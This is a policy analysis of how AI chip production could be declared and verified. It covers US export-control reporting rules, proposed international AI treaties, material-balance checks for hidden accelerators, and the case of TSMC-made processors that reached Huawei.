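Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence, whatever the destination, to ship certain advanced AI chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that only designers based in Taiwan or two groups of mostly allied countries can qualify as authorized. Israeli designers cannot qualify and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

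The rule also removes two of the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, several other restricted countries, or five newly controlled ones (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is no longer enough to overcome the presumption in these cases.

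TSMC's reaction suggests how strong this pressure is. It reportedly put several shipments for Chinese and other customers on hold while it checked whether they complied. In 2021, it had declined to give the Commerce Department data on specific customers. The checks also burden designers of phone and car chips, who are not the intended target.

Exporters file the only regular reports that law firms describe in the new rule. Shipments of AI chips to the five newly controlled countries need a licence unless the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports under a new section, 743.10. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports must contain.

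| Who | What BIS can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter using the exception for American-owned recipients in the five countries | Parties and their ultimate parents, destination, other end users, control category, product name and stock code, TPP, quantity and date | By the first business day of the following month |
| Exporter selling to a foreign data centre | The data centre's checks on its own customers | The exporter must be able to supply it |
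| Exporter using an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content | An online filing on the exempt use | When it relies on the exemption |
| Foundry or packaging company working for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized | A licence application | Before shipping the chips |

The second row supports a ban on supplying foreign data centres without a licence if they give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s.

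The monthly reporting requirement is the closest American rule to the shipment declaration an AI agreement would need. Each report identifies the model, the quantity and the buyer's parent company. An exporter would have to report a 30 November shipment on 1 December, months sooner than under the IAEA's yearly declarations. Exporters may find one day too short to report shipments made at the end of a month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* links to filing instructions and warns that they may change.

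However, the reports cover only part of the trade. Suppose the invented fab's monthly output of 168,000 accelerators consists entirely of controlled chips. Of these, 100,000 go to data centres in the United States, 40,000 to Germany and 28,000 to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia. The monthly reports would show only the 28,000, or one in six. A company that bought nothing for the five countries would not appear, and no report would include the fab's spare capacity or chips still in a warehouse.

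Extending the same form to every country looks possible under BIS's export powers. Covering domestic sales as well would need another legal basis, such as section 705, because a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported.

### Equipment makers

Neither of the 2026 rules appears to place a comparable duty on equipment makers, whose main obligations come from earlier controls, including the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). That rule extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made tools that contain even one American chip. The bureau also told exporters to presume that every tool contains one, so Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rule affects virtually all chip-making equipment worldwide.

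BIS licensing has little effect on some of the largest makers, because BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with controls of their own. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly apply to their own governments for licences. An American company such as Lam Research applies to BIS to sell a controlled tool to China, and the application identifies the tool, the buyer and the intended use. BIS learns about that sale, but not how many tools the company has built, how many customers are waiting, or how many of its machines are already running.

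BIS could ask for those figures as a condition of the licence. If it asked only about the licensed tools, it would get a record of equipment going to Chinese fabs, which would help it judge how many accelerators Huawei might obtain. The 2024 rule's provisions on foreign-made tools apply to sales to China and to particular listed fabs, so reports tied to those licences would also omit the machines going to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and SK hynix's and Samsung's in South Korea, where most of the world's AI accelerators and HBM are fabricated.

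## Proposed AI agreements that would monitor chip production

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would track every AI chip from the factory to a known data centre, including chips that never leave the country and so aren't covered by export licences. They want to limit how powerful AI systems become, and they focus on chips because chips are easier to count than software or expertise. Most of the detail in the proposals concerns chip owners. Chipmakers would face close monitoring, but even the most detailed draft does not require them to declare their capacity or utilisation.

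### A draft treaty from MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and want governments to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe.

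The draft would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Because this limit is low, factory records would have to be very accurate. If the hypothetical fab's accelerators were as powerful as H100s and 0.1 percent of its monthly output went missing, the 168 missing chips would be enough for nine clusters above the limit.

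Under Article VI, monitoring starts when a factory makes processor chips or HBM and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. It then covers each sale and transfer until the chips are installed in a declared facility. A plant that closes or stops making AI chips stays under supervision until the treaty's technical body is satisfied with the changeover.

A factory must stop making AI chips if nobody can monitor it properly or if monitoring has not started. It may resume when the technical body declares that acceptable monitoring is in place, but Article VI sets no deadline for that decision. The threat of a shutdown gives a chipmaker a much stronger reason to cooperate than the $10,000 fine for refusing an American survey. At $27,000 per H200, the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, a month of the hypothetical fab's output would be worth about $4.5 billion. But a factory could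 lose that income through no fault of its own, for example if two governments disagreed about where to put the cameras.

The table lists the draft's main requirements for chips and chipmaking equipment. These requirements apply to governments, which would need domestic laws to impose them on companies.

| Subject | What the draft requires | When | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters above the 16-chip limit | A register of locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | How inspectors would check chip use |
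| Transfers of AI chips | Notice to the technical body, which must approve them | At least 14 days before | Whether unfinished chips count |
| Factories | Monitoring of production and of each chip's later movements | From fabrication onwards | Which factories and chips count, how to monitor them, and what they report |
| Transfers of chip-making equipment | Approval by the treaty's council | Before the transfer | The full list of equipment |
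| Annual output | A limit, if the council wants one | Not stated | The number, the unit and each producer's share |

The owner of a small cluster would therefore know almost exactly what to report, but a foundry would have to wait for an annex that has not yet been written. The article does not mention wafer starts, yield or spare capacity. The annex would also have to settle, for example, how to treat rejected chips. Under Article V, a defective AI chip counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged to certify its destruction. If that applied to chips that fail their first test, the hypothetical fab would need certificates for 144,000 rejects a month.

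An appendix on finding existing chips contains the clearest request for producers' records. National authorities would collect several years of sales records from designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records without seeing all of them. The records would help trace old chips to their buyers, but would not cover a factory's unsold stock or idle production lines.

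### Who would receive the data

Under the agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring and have a division for chip tracking and manufacturing. An Executive Council would supervise the technical body and set policy. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and Article X forbids it to filter or withhold anything. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on judging the evidence for themselves. Two foreign governments would therefore see whatever a Korean memory maker reported.

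The United States or China could also block a challenge inspection, such as one at a fab in Arizona or Shanghai, because the council can order these inspections only by consensus. Other countries would have no veto and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join a treaty led by China. The paper suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the IAEA and the United States, so that TSMC could be monitored without Taiwan becoming a party. But the nuclear arrangement is a weak precedent, because the technical body would have to pass TSMC's data to Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan would have no seat on the council.

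### Limits on annual production

The council could also limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, without building a stockpile that would help a country break away from the agreement and develop superintelligence quickly.

The draft gives no figure, but by a rough calculation such a limit could allow about 7 million chips a year, just over a quarter of the 26 million that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If chips last four years, replacing them takes about 5 million a year, and allowing the stock to grow by 10 percent a year adds 2 million. Epoch AI and DIGITIMES may not count the same chips, and the stock has probably grown since Epoch AI's count, but a limit of this kind would clearly cost the industry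 much of its expected sales.

The effect of a limit also depends on its unit. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100. A limit on the number of chips would let owners replace 5 million H100s with 5 million B200s, more than doubling their computing power. If the limit were in H100-equivalents, the unit the draft uses for clusters, they could buy only about 2.2 million B200s.

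A more basic problem is that the limit applies to output, although its stated purpose is to prevent excess production capacity. Suppose the invented fab uses 12 percent of its wafers to make 20,160 accelerators a month. It could stay within its limit for years while making phone chips with the rest of its wafers, then switch them all to accelerators and make 168,000 a month. It would need more HBM and packaging to finish them, so the council might get more warning by limiting capacity at HBM and packaging plants. In either case, the council would need to know what each plant could make, and Article VI does not require anyone to declare that.

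Controls on new equipment would partly make up for this omission by slowing the growth of capacity, but they would not affect the tools that factories already have.

### What other proposals ask of chipmakers

An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), comes closer to proposing a declaration of capacity. It lists ways for countries to check each other's compliance. Important companies in the supply chain would register their factories with a central verifier and document each transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would visit fabs to check, among other things, that they "have the manufacturing capacity claimed".

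Someone must therefore have claimed a production capacity, but the report does not specify who would make the claim, in what unit or how often. It leaves many details of production tracking to future work. A registry entry might contain only a company's name and address, or it might also include monthly wafer starts for each process.

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, partly because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. They use "highly feasible" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle. They are less confident about tracking parts and materials, which they expect to take one to three years, and they doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, and they assume worldwide political will comparable to that in the United States after the attacks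 of 11 September 2001. The ratings are therefore evidence about engineering, and offer little evidence about whether a foundry or its government would agree to monitoring.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how data centres use thousands of chips at a time. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The declarations it describes mainly cover what AI developers have done with their chips.

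The first layer would still affect chipmakers, because it depends on how they design their products. Nvidia, for example, might have to adopt security features that both countries had examined. Inspectors might also scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design files, to check that nobody had added a hidden way around the controls. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. Unlike a count of wafers, it would expose some of the designer's most valuable secrets.

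Koopmanschap and Barten compare these three works with five others:

- *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues
- *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues

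The table shows their findings on the measures closest to production.

| Proposal | Tracks production | Inspects fabs | Caps production | Registers chip locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
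| Aguirre | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

Six of the eight proposed agreements would track chip production, three would require fab inspections and two would cap output. None of the measures compared is a regular declaration of capacity or utilisation. The entry for the MIRI treaty may understate its measures, since the treaty's annex could well include fab inspections.

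Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, which is of limited use for measuring production. If a fab made 168,000 accelerators in a month and buyers registered 150,000, the registry alone would not reveal the other 18,000, which might be in a warehouse, on a ship or in a secret data centre. To detect the gap, the authority would also need a registry of production volumes that records each chip when it leaves the factory.

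### The argument that production control is feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the agreement is feasible because few companies are involved. Governments would track each new chip and would normally bar chips and chip-making equipment from leaving the agreement's control. Any fab that inspectors could not track would stop production. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt all production of new AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten also consider feasible because there are so few plants to close.

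They then ask what would happen if dangerous AI needed less computing power. Tracking and transfer controls would still work in principle, though stealing enough chips in transit would become easier. The rule for fabs would weaken, because a country might be able to make simpler chips in a secret factory. They do not expect this in the next few years, and they think hidden data centres would become a problem first, because at any given level of computing power a secret fab would be larger and easier to find.

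The supply chain is concentrated, which makes the argument plausible for TSMC, ASML and the three main HBM makers. It is weaker for China, where Huawei, SMIC and CXMT are developing a separate supply chain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's progress but still consider monitoring quite feasible.

The consensus among the eight proposals is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Aaron Scher is the lead author of two of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their framework from his proposed treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten treat their plan for controlling production as technically sufficient without testing it, and they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They accept that the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems they set aside may stop an agreement before any technical limit does, so their conclusion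 is best read as a claim about what willing governments could do.

### Trade secrets

Scher and colleagues list possible leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their monitoring plan. Chipmakers would have good reason to worry about leaks, because the two governments that received all the data would each have a domestic industry that could profit from it. Intel and China's SMIC compete with TSMC, and Micron and CXMT compete with SK hynix. TSMC withheld customer data from the US Commerce Department even during the 2021 chip shortage.

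The draft requires the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial secrets, and inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection may share only information relevant to the agreement. Baker and colleagues add that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They recommend technology that can check a claim without revealing the data behind it, and they would exempt small users of AI chips from verification.

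These are reasonable protections against thieves and careless officials. They don't help a company that objects to the authorised recipients, because the technical body is not allowed to withhold anything from the US or Chinese government. The surest protection under this draft would be to collect less. For instance, the annex could require the number of working and rejected accelerators from each TSMC plant, but not the yields at each production step or the names of customers who buy other chips.

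### A lasting advantage for today's producers

An agreement could also make it very hard for new producers to enter the market. Under the MIRI draft, both the United States and China would have to approve every transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country. If Lam Research in California sold an etching tool to Micron in Idaho for an HBM line, China could block the sale. If ASML sold a lithography machine to a new Japanese or Indian company, either the United States or China could block it.

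Equipment for ordinary chips could move freely between members, but the same tools often make both ordinary and AI chips, so how much of the industry needed permission would depend on the definition in the annex. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods, which would stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders with a new process.

Scher and colleagues would treat equipment more strictly than chips because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A country might join, build up its own supply chain and then leave. They also want advanced chipmaking to remain in a few countries, because that makes it easier to monitor. Members without fabs would get chips on easier terms, since the technical body would normally approve sales between members. More countries could also join the council.

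This defence is coherent, but it supports the objection. The system works better with fewer producers, so it favours today's producers by design. TSMC and Nvidia would face fewer competitors, but they might have to cut output and could not freely develop better AI chips. They would therefore have much less reason to support the agreement than chemical companies had to support their treaty, which did not limit sales of their bulk products.

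### Countries that are building their own supply

The countries whose participation matters most may have the weakest reasons to join. China has spent heavily on domestic chipmaking because the United States restricted its access to foreign chips and tools. Under the draft, it would gain a seat on the council but give the United States a veto over its equipment purchases. To withdraw, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either move its advanced chipmaking equipment to a council-approved location abroad or permanently disable it. A government that values its fabs as protection against foreign pressure would lose much of that protection by joining.

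Proponents of the draft agreement respond that staying out would be worse than joining. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to outsiders, and would need authorisation to sell them other chips made on 28-nanometre or more advanced processes. Members could make and own AI chips under supervision without fear of sanctions or attack. The draft permits sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against an actor trying to build superintelligence in breach of its rules.

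The threat of losing foreign supplies is strong against a country that imports all its chips but much weaker against one with its own fabs. Whether China had reason to join would depend mostly on whether its leaders shared the fear of superintelligence behind the proposal. If they did, they might value a limit on American production more than full control of their own.

Baker and colleagues suggest a more commercial incentive. If governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they might replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules. American companies could then sell more chips, and Chinese companies could buy more for harmless purposes, which both sides already want. However, the verification methods still need a great deal of research, and a country that has learned to distrust foreign suppliers might keep building its own fabs anyway.

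### From proposal to policy

All eight proposals come from researchers and advocacy groups. It is unclear whether any government has adopted or formally proposed a similar duty on chipmakers. The monthly export reports that the United States introduced in November 2026 do not cover total production or capacity.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, so they also outlined gradual steps towards it. The United States and China would first track hardware and make limited declarations about it. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the capacity of their data centres. Talks on monitoring chip production would come only in the third stage, and the treaty in the fourth. A government interested mainly in production could instead ask for factory totals in the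 first stage, since a few companies already have the figures and could report them before any agreement on inspections.

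## Checking a chip production declaration

A chipmaker or packaging company that wanted to hide accelerators could understate its output, exaggerate its losses or leave a warehouse out of its declaration. An authority can check the figures against what suppliers delivered and customers received. This should expose a large omission, but a company could still hide a few percent of its output unless inspectors count the stock and rejects in its plants.

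### A material balance for memory

A material balance is the kind of calculation OPCW inspectors make at chemical plants. For memory at a packaging plant, it comes to zero if the figures are complete and correct:

opening stock + deliveries − parts in finished products − losses − closing stock = 0

The hypothetical fab described earlier makes enough processors for 168,000 accelerators a month. Each accelerator needs eight HBM stacks, for a total of 1,344,000. Suppose the packaging plant declares that it finished 168,000 accelerators, but the memory makers declare that they delivered 1,600,000 stacks to it. The extra 256,000 stacks are enough for 32,000 more accelerators.

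Some of that memory may have gone into accelerators that failed. If 5 percent fail and the plant cannot reuse their memory, it has to start about 176,800 to finish 168,000. That accounts for another 71,000 stacks. The plant may also have stored some of the delivery.

| Explanations accepted | Stacks still missing | Accelerators they could go into |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256,000 | 32,000 |
| 5% packaging losses | about 185,000 | about 23,000 |
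| 5% losses, and 100,000 stacks added to stock | about 85,000 | about 10,700 |

The 85,000 stacks in the last row could be on a lorry, at another packaging plant, or on their way back to a memory maker after failing a test, so they do not prove that anyone cheated. But inspectors now know what quantity to ask about and whose delivery records to request.

They can also check the explanations against the number of processors. To start 176,800 accelerators, the plant needs about 353,700 processors, but the fab makes only 336,000 a month. If the rest did not come from stock or another foundry, the plant cannot have lost 5 percent of the accelerators it started, and the gap goes back to 32,000 accelerators. Those would need another 64,000 processors, so either the missing memory is in storage or the foundry's declaration is also wrong.

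A company that hides accelerators therefore needs several suppliers to file false figures too. That would be hard to arrange among TSMC in Taiwan and three competing memory makers in South Korea and the United States, but much easier in a country whose government could instruct the foundry, the memory maker and the chip designer to file matching figures.

A balance based on HBM also misses accelerators that do not use it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, half of them a model called the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. An authority that counted only HBM could overlook all 750,000 of them.

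### Losses, stock and timing

Suppose the packaging plant declares a 5 percent loss but loses only 2 percent, close to what TSMC reportedly achieves. From 176,800 starts, it would finish about 173,300 accelerators and could hide 5,300 of them. After two months it would have enough for a 10,000-chip data centre, and its memory balance would still come to zero.

The fab can also hide output by understating its yield. Each percentage point of yield amounts to 2,400 accelerators a month. If inspectors' yield estimates were randomly too high or too low by about one point each month, the errors would partly cancel and add up to roughly 8,300 accelerators over a year (2,400 × √12). If the fab understated its yield by one point every month, the total would be 28,800. Inspectors should therefore look for small errors that always go in the same direction.

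Inspectors can also ask to see the rejects. A plant that claims a 5 percent loss has to show about 8,800 failed accelerators, but if it really lost only 2 percent, it would have about 3,500. Inspectors could count the rejects, retest a sample and watch the plant destroy them so that it can't present them again the next month.

Stock is harder to check because it can be moved. The 185,000 missing stacks in the example equal only about three and a half days of deliveries. Finished accelerators also contain memory. The roughly 950,000 H200s that IFP counts in Nvidia's stock in early 2026 held 5.7 million stacks. Inspectors would have to count the stock in all of a company's warehouses at the same time, or seal the warehouses, so that the company could not move boxes between them and have the same boxes counted twice.

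A balance also has to match each month's accelerators with the wafers started in the month when their production began. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If a fab increases its wafer starts by 5 percent a month, the wafers it starts this month will support 16 percent more accelerators than it finishes this month if production takes three months, and 48 percent more if it takes eight. An inspector who compared wafer starts and finished accelerators from the same month would therefore find a large gap even if the company had reported both accurately.

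### Equipment records and fab inspections

A fab cannot print more wafers than its lithography machines allow. In the earlier example, one machine supports 4,500 wafer starts a month, so five could print up to 22,500. If the equipment maker has delivered five such machines to a fab that declares a capacity of 10,000, the fab's owner has to explain what the extra machines are for. Service visits and orders for spare parts give some idea of how heavily a fab uses its machines.

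Sales records miss later transfers of equipment within a country. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) describes how the Shanghai affiliate of a German engineering company arranged for Chinese suppliers to transfer 884 items to SMIC in 2021 and 2022. The items crossed no border, and the company itself reported the transfers to BIS. They were small items, such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters, worth about $3,200 each on average. A lithography machine would be much harder to transfer unnoticed, but a fab needs thousands of small parts, and an authority could not expect to track them all.

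Public accounts are an even rougher guide to where equipment goes. Besi, which makes machines for bonding one chip on top of another, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. EV Group, another important supplier of bonding machines, is privately owned and publishes no comparable figures. Chinese companies are also starting to sell equipment, which foreign sales records would not include.

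Inspectors inside a fab can count the machines, check their serial numbers against the equipment makers' delivery records and read the production logs. Chipmakers keep detailed logs of each batch of wafers to trace defects. To test whether the logs are genuine, inspectors could pick several batches at random and ask to see them on the factory floor, then compare the logs' totals with the machines' own counters and the fab's purchases of blank wafers.

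A visit can also help inspectors determine how much of the fab's output is for AI. A wafer with 60 large processors looks different from one with hundreds of small phone chips, and each design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates used in printing. Inspectors could record the size and number of chips without copying the design. However, a fab could schedule its AI wafers between visits, so inspectors would also need continuous logs or cameras. Visits also can't cover fabs that inspectors don't know about.

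### Electricity, materials, customs records and whistleblowers

Electricity use can show that a supposedly closed plant is running, but it is a poor measure of output because clean rooms need filtered, temperature-controlled air day and night, even when orders are weak. It also reveals little about which chips a plant makes. If the invented fab moved 1,000 wafers a month from phone chips to accelerators, it could make 21,000 more accelerators with little change in its electricity bill.

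Blank wafers are a better measure than electricity because every wafer start uses one. If the fab declares 8,000 starts but buys 10,000 blanks, the other 2,000 could become 42,000 accelerators. Some blanks will be test wafers that never become products and some will go into stock, so inspectors would need records of both. Neither blank wafers nor electricity show which chips a fab is making.

Customs records can help inspectors catch a company that declares no exports but ships chips abroad. However, they don't cover chips that stay in the country, and the same tariff code may cover both accelerators and ordinary processors. Accelerators exported inside finished servers can fall under a different code. The many mismatches in trade figures under the Chemical Weapons Convention also suggest that inspectors would get frequent false alarms.

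Plant workers may know about a deception that leaves no trace in the accounts. Scher and Thiergart include chip production among the claims that whistleblowers and staff interviews could help verify. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

A diversion is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With five people, it is 10 percent. These figures are rough because people's decisions would not be independent, and a government that organised the deception could frighten all of them into silence. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without that government's cooperation, but other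 countries may find it hard to verify the agencies' findings.

### What outsiders can estimate

Some researchers already estimate AI chip output without mandatory declarations. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). This unit compares chips by their speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 5.9 million chips in 2026 alone, equivalent to about 23 million H100s.

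Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue the company reports from AI computing. It splits this revenue among chip models using what executives tell investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. The result is sensitive to that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to the H100 and H200, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

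Nvidia's chief executive provided a rare test of the method when he disclosed total shipments outside China through October 2025.

| Nvidia generation | Disclosed by Nvidia | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

He actually gave the Blackwell figure as six million, because he counted the two processors in each accelerator separately. A declaration form that did not define its unit could lead to a twofold error.

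Accuracy within 15 percent is good for an outside estimate but not enough to check a declaration. If Nvidia had declared 2.54 million Blackwells and hidden the other 460,000, Epoch AI's estimate would have matched the false figure. The usual range in Epoch AI's database is even wider, at a factor of two.

Google and Amazon use most of their chips themselves, so Epoch AI estimates their production less directly. For Google, it estimates what the company pays Broadcom, then divides by a price per chip based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, one of Epoch AI's models starts from the data centres where the chips are installed and gives 1.9 million chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon has disclosed about 1.4 million, near the bottom of that range.

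Even a good estimate of output does not show where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China in general and the rest to small and unknown owners.

### Estimates for Chinese producers

Estimates for Huawei vary much more. The table combines figures collected by Epoch AI, including those from the broker Bernstein and the Chinese news site 36kr, with SemiAnalysis's totals, which The Decoder reported in *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The 910B and 910C are successive models of Huawei's Ascend chip.

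| Estimate by | Ascend units, 2024 | Ascend units, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
| 36kr | about 400,000 (910B only) | None given |
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | None given |
| Bloomberg | None given | about 300,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | None given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 450,000 | about 800,000 |

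The estimates of total output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, in which case part of the disagreement is about definitions. Huawei's projections for 2025 and 2026 mix processors it already had in stock with estimates of how many new ones would work, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by IEEE ComSoc. The higher estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C.

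Epoch AI estimated what Huawei could still make in 2026 by doing, in effect, a material balance from outside the company. It started with the 13 million or so HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before American controls took effect, and assumed that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The accelerators Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contain about 6.1 million stacks. If only 80 percent of packages worked, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, at eight stacks each and the same yield.

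The estimate depends heavily on the assumed packaging yield. At 70 percent, the remaining stock would make 150,000 accelerators, and at 90 percent, 410,000. Changing Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile by ten percentage points has the same effect. Epoch AI adds 150,000 accelerators for memory smuggled in 2025, a quantity it infers from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. Huawei could replace most of these guesses with figures from its own records, which outsiders cannot see.

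Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose shares trade in Shanghai, publishes its unit output. It made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to Epoch AI, so about 10,000 apparently went into inventory. These totals include both accelerators and small chips that sell for about $65 each. Epoch AI estimates that 110,000 of the chips sold were accelerators.

Cambricon's figures for 2024 are less clear. Its reported growth rates imply that it made about 25,000 chips but sold 39,000. Epoch AI treats the 25,000 as accelerators and the other roughly 14,000 as small chips. But the difference must have come from stock, and the totals do not show which products Cambricon took from it. An official form would need separate figures for each product's output, sales and stock.

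### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American export controls. In October 2024, it emerged that the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. It had also told American officials about a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor, according to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

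Huawei said that it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect and that it had "never launched the 910B chip", according to Taipei Times (2024). The physical evidence was stronger than this denial. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC processors in several samples of the newer 910C, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

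A teardown can show who made a chip but not how many exist. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts the number at more than 2.9 million, according to The Decoder. Each 910C needs two processors, so this would be enough for about 1 million or 1.45 million accelerators, before packaging losses. The hypothetical fab would take six to nine months to make that many processors.

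Accurate output figures from TSMC would not have exposed the diversion. TSMC could have truthfully declared every wafer it started, every chip that worked and every shipment to Sophgo, and its material balance would have come to zero. The false information was about who would use the chips. Customs records would not have helped much either, because a Chinese company had openly ordered the chips.

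Inspectors would have had to follow the chips beyond the foundry. If Sophgo had been required to declare where each processor went next, it would have needed to name a packaging plant, a source of memory and a data centre for about 2 million processors. Inspectors could then have visited some of these sites. TSMC could also have compared the design with Huawei's known chips before starting production. BIS's later foundry rules rely on similar checks of customers and their chips.

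Still, TSMC knows how many processors it sold to Sophgo, and a declaration with a count by customer would have given officials that number as soon as the teardown linked the two companies. TechInsights found the chip only after Huawei had put it in a product and TSMC had already shipped a large quantity. If a government kept its accelerators in a closed military facility, outside analysts could not get a sample to take apart.

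### How large a secret fab would have to be

A secret fab would need few wafers. The hypothetical fab gets 21 accelerators from each wafer, so it could fill a 10,000-chip data centre with fewer than 500 wafers. A country using older equipment would need more. If only 20 percent of its processors worked and each accelerator ran at half the speed of an H100, or about the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, each wafer would provide the equivalent of three H100s.

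| H100-equivalents a year | Wafers a month, invented fab (if its accelerators match the H100) | Wafers a month, older process |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 278 |
| 100,000 | 397 | 2,778 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,968 | 27,778 |

These figures broadly match an estimate in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* that 20,000 wafers a month could produce several million chips a year. Under the table's assumptions, that many wafers would make between 1.4 and 5 million accelerators a year.

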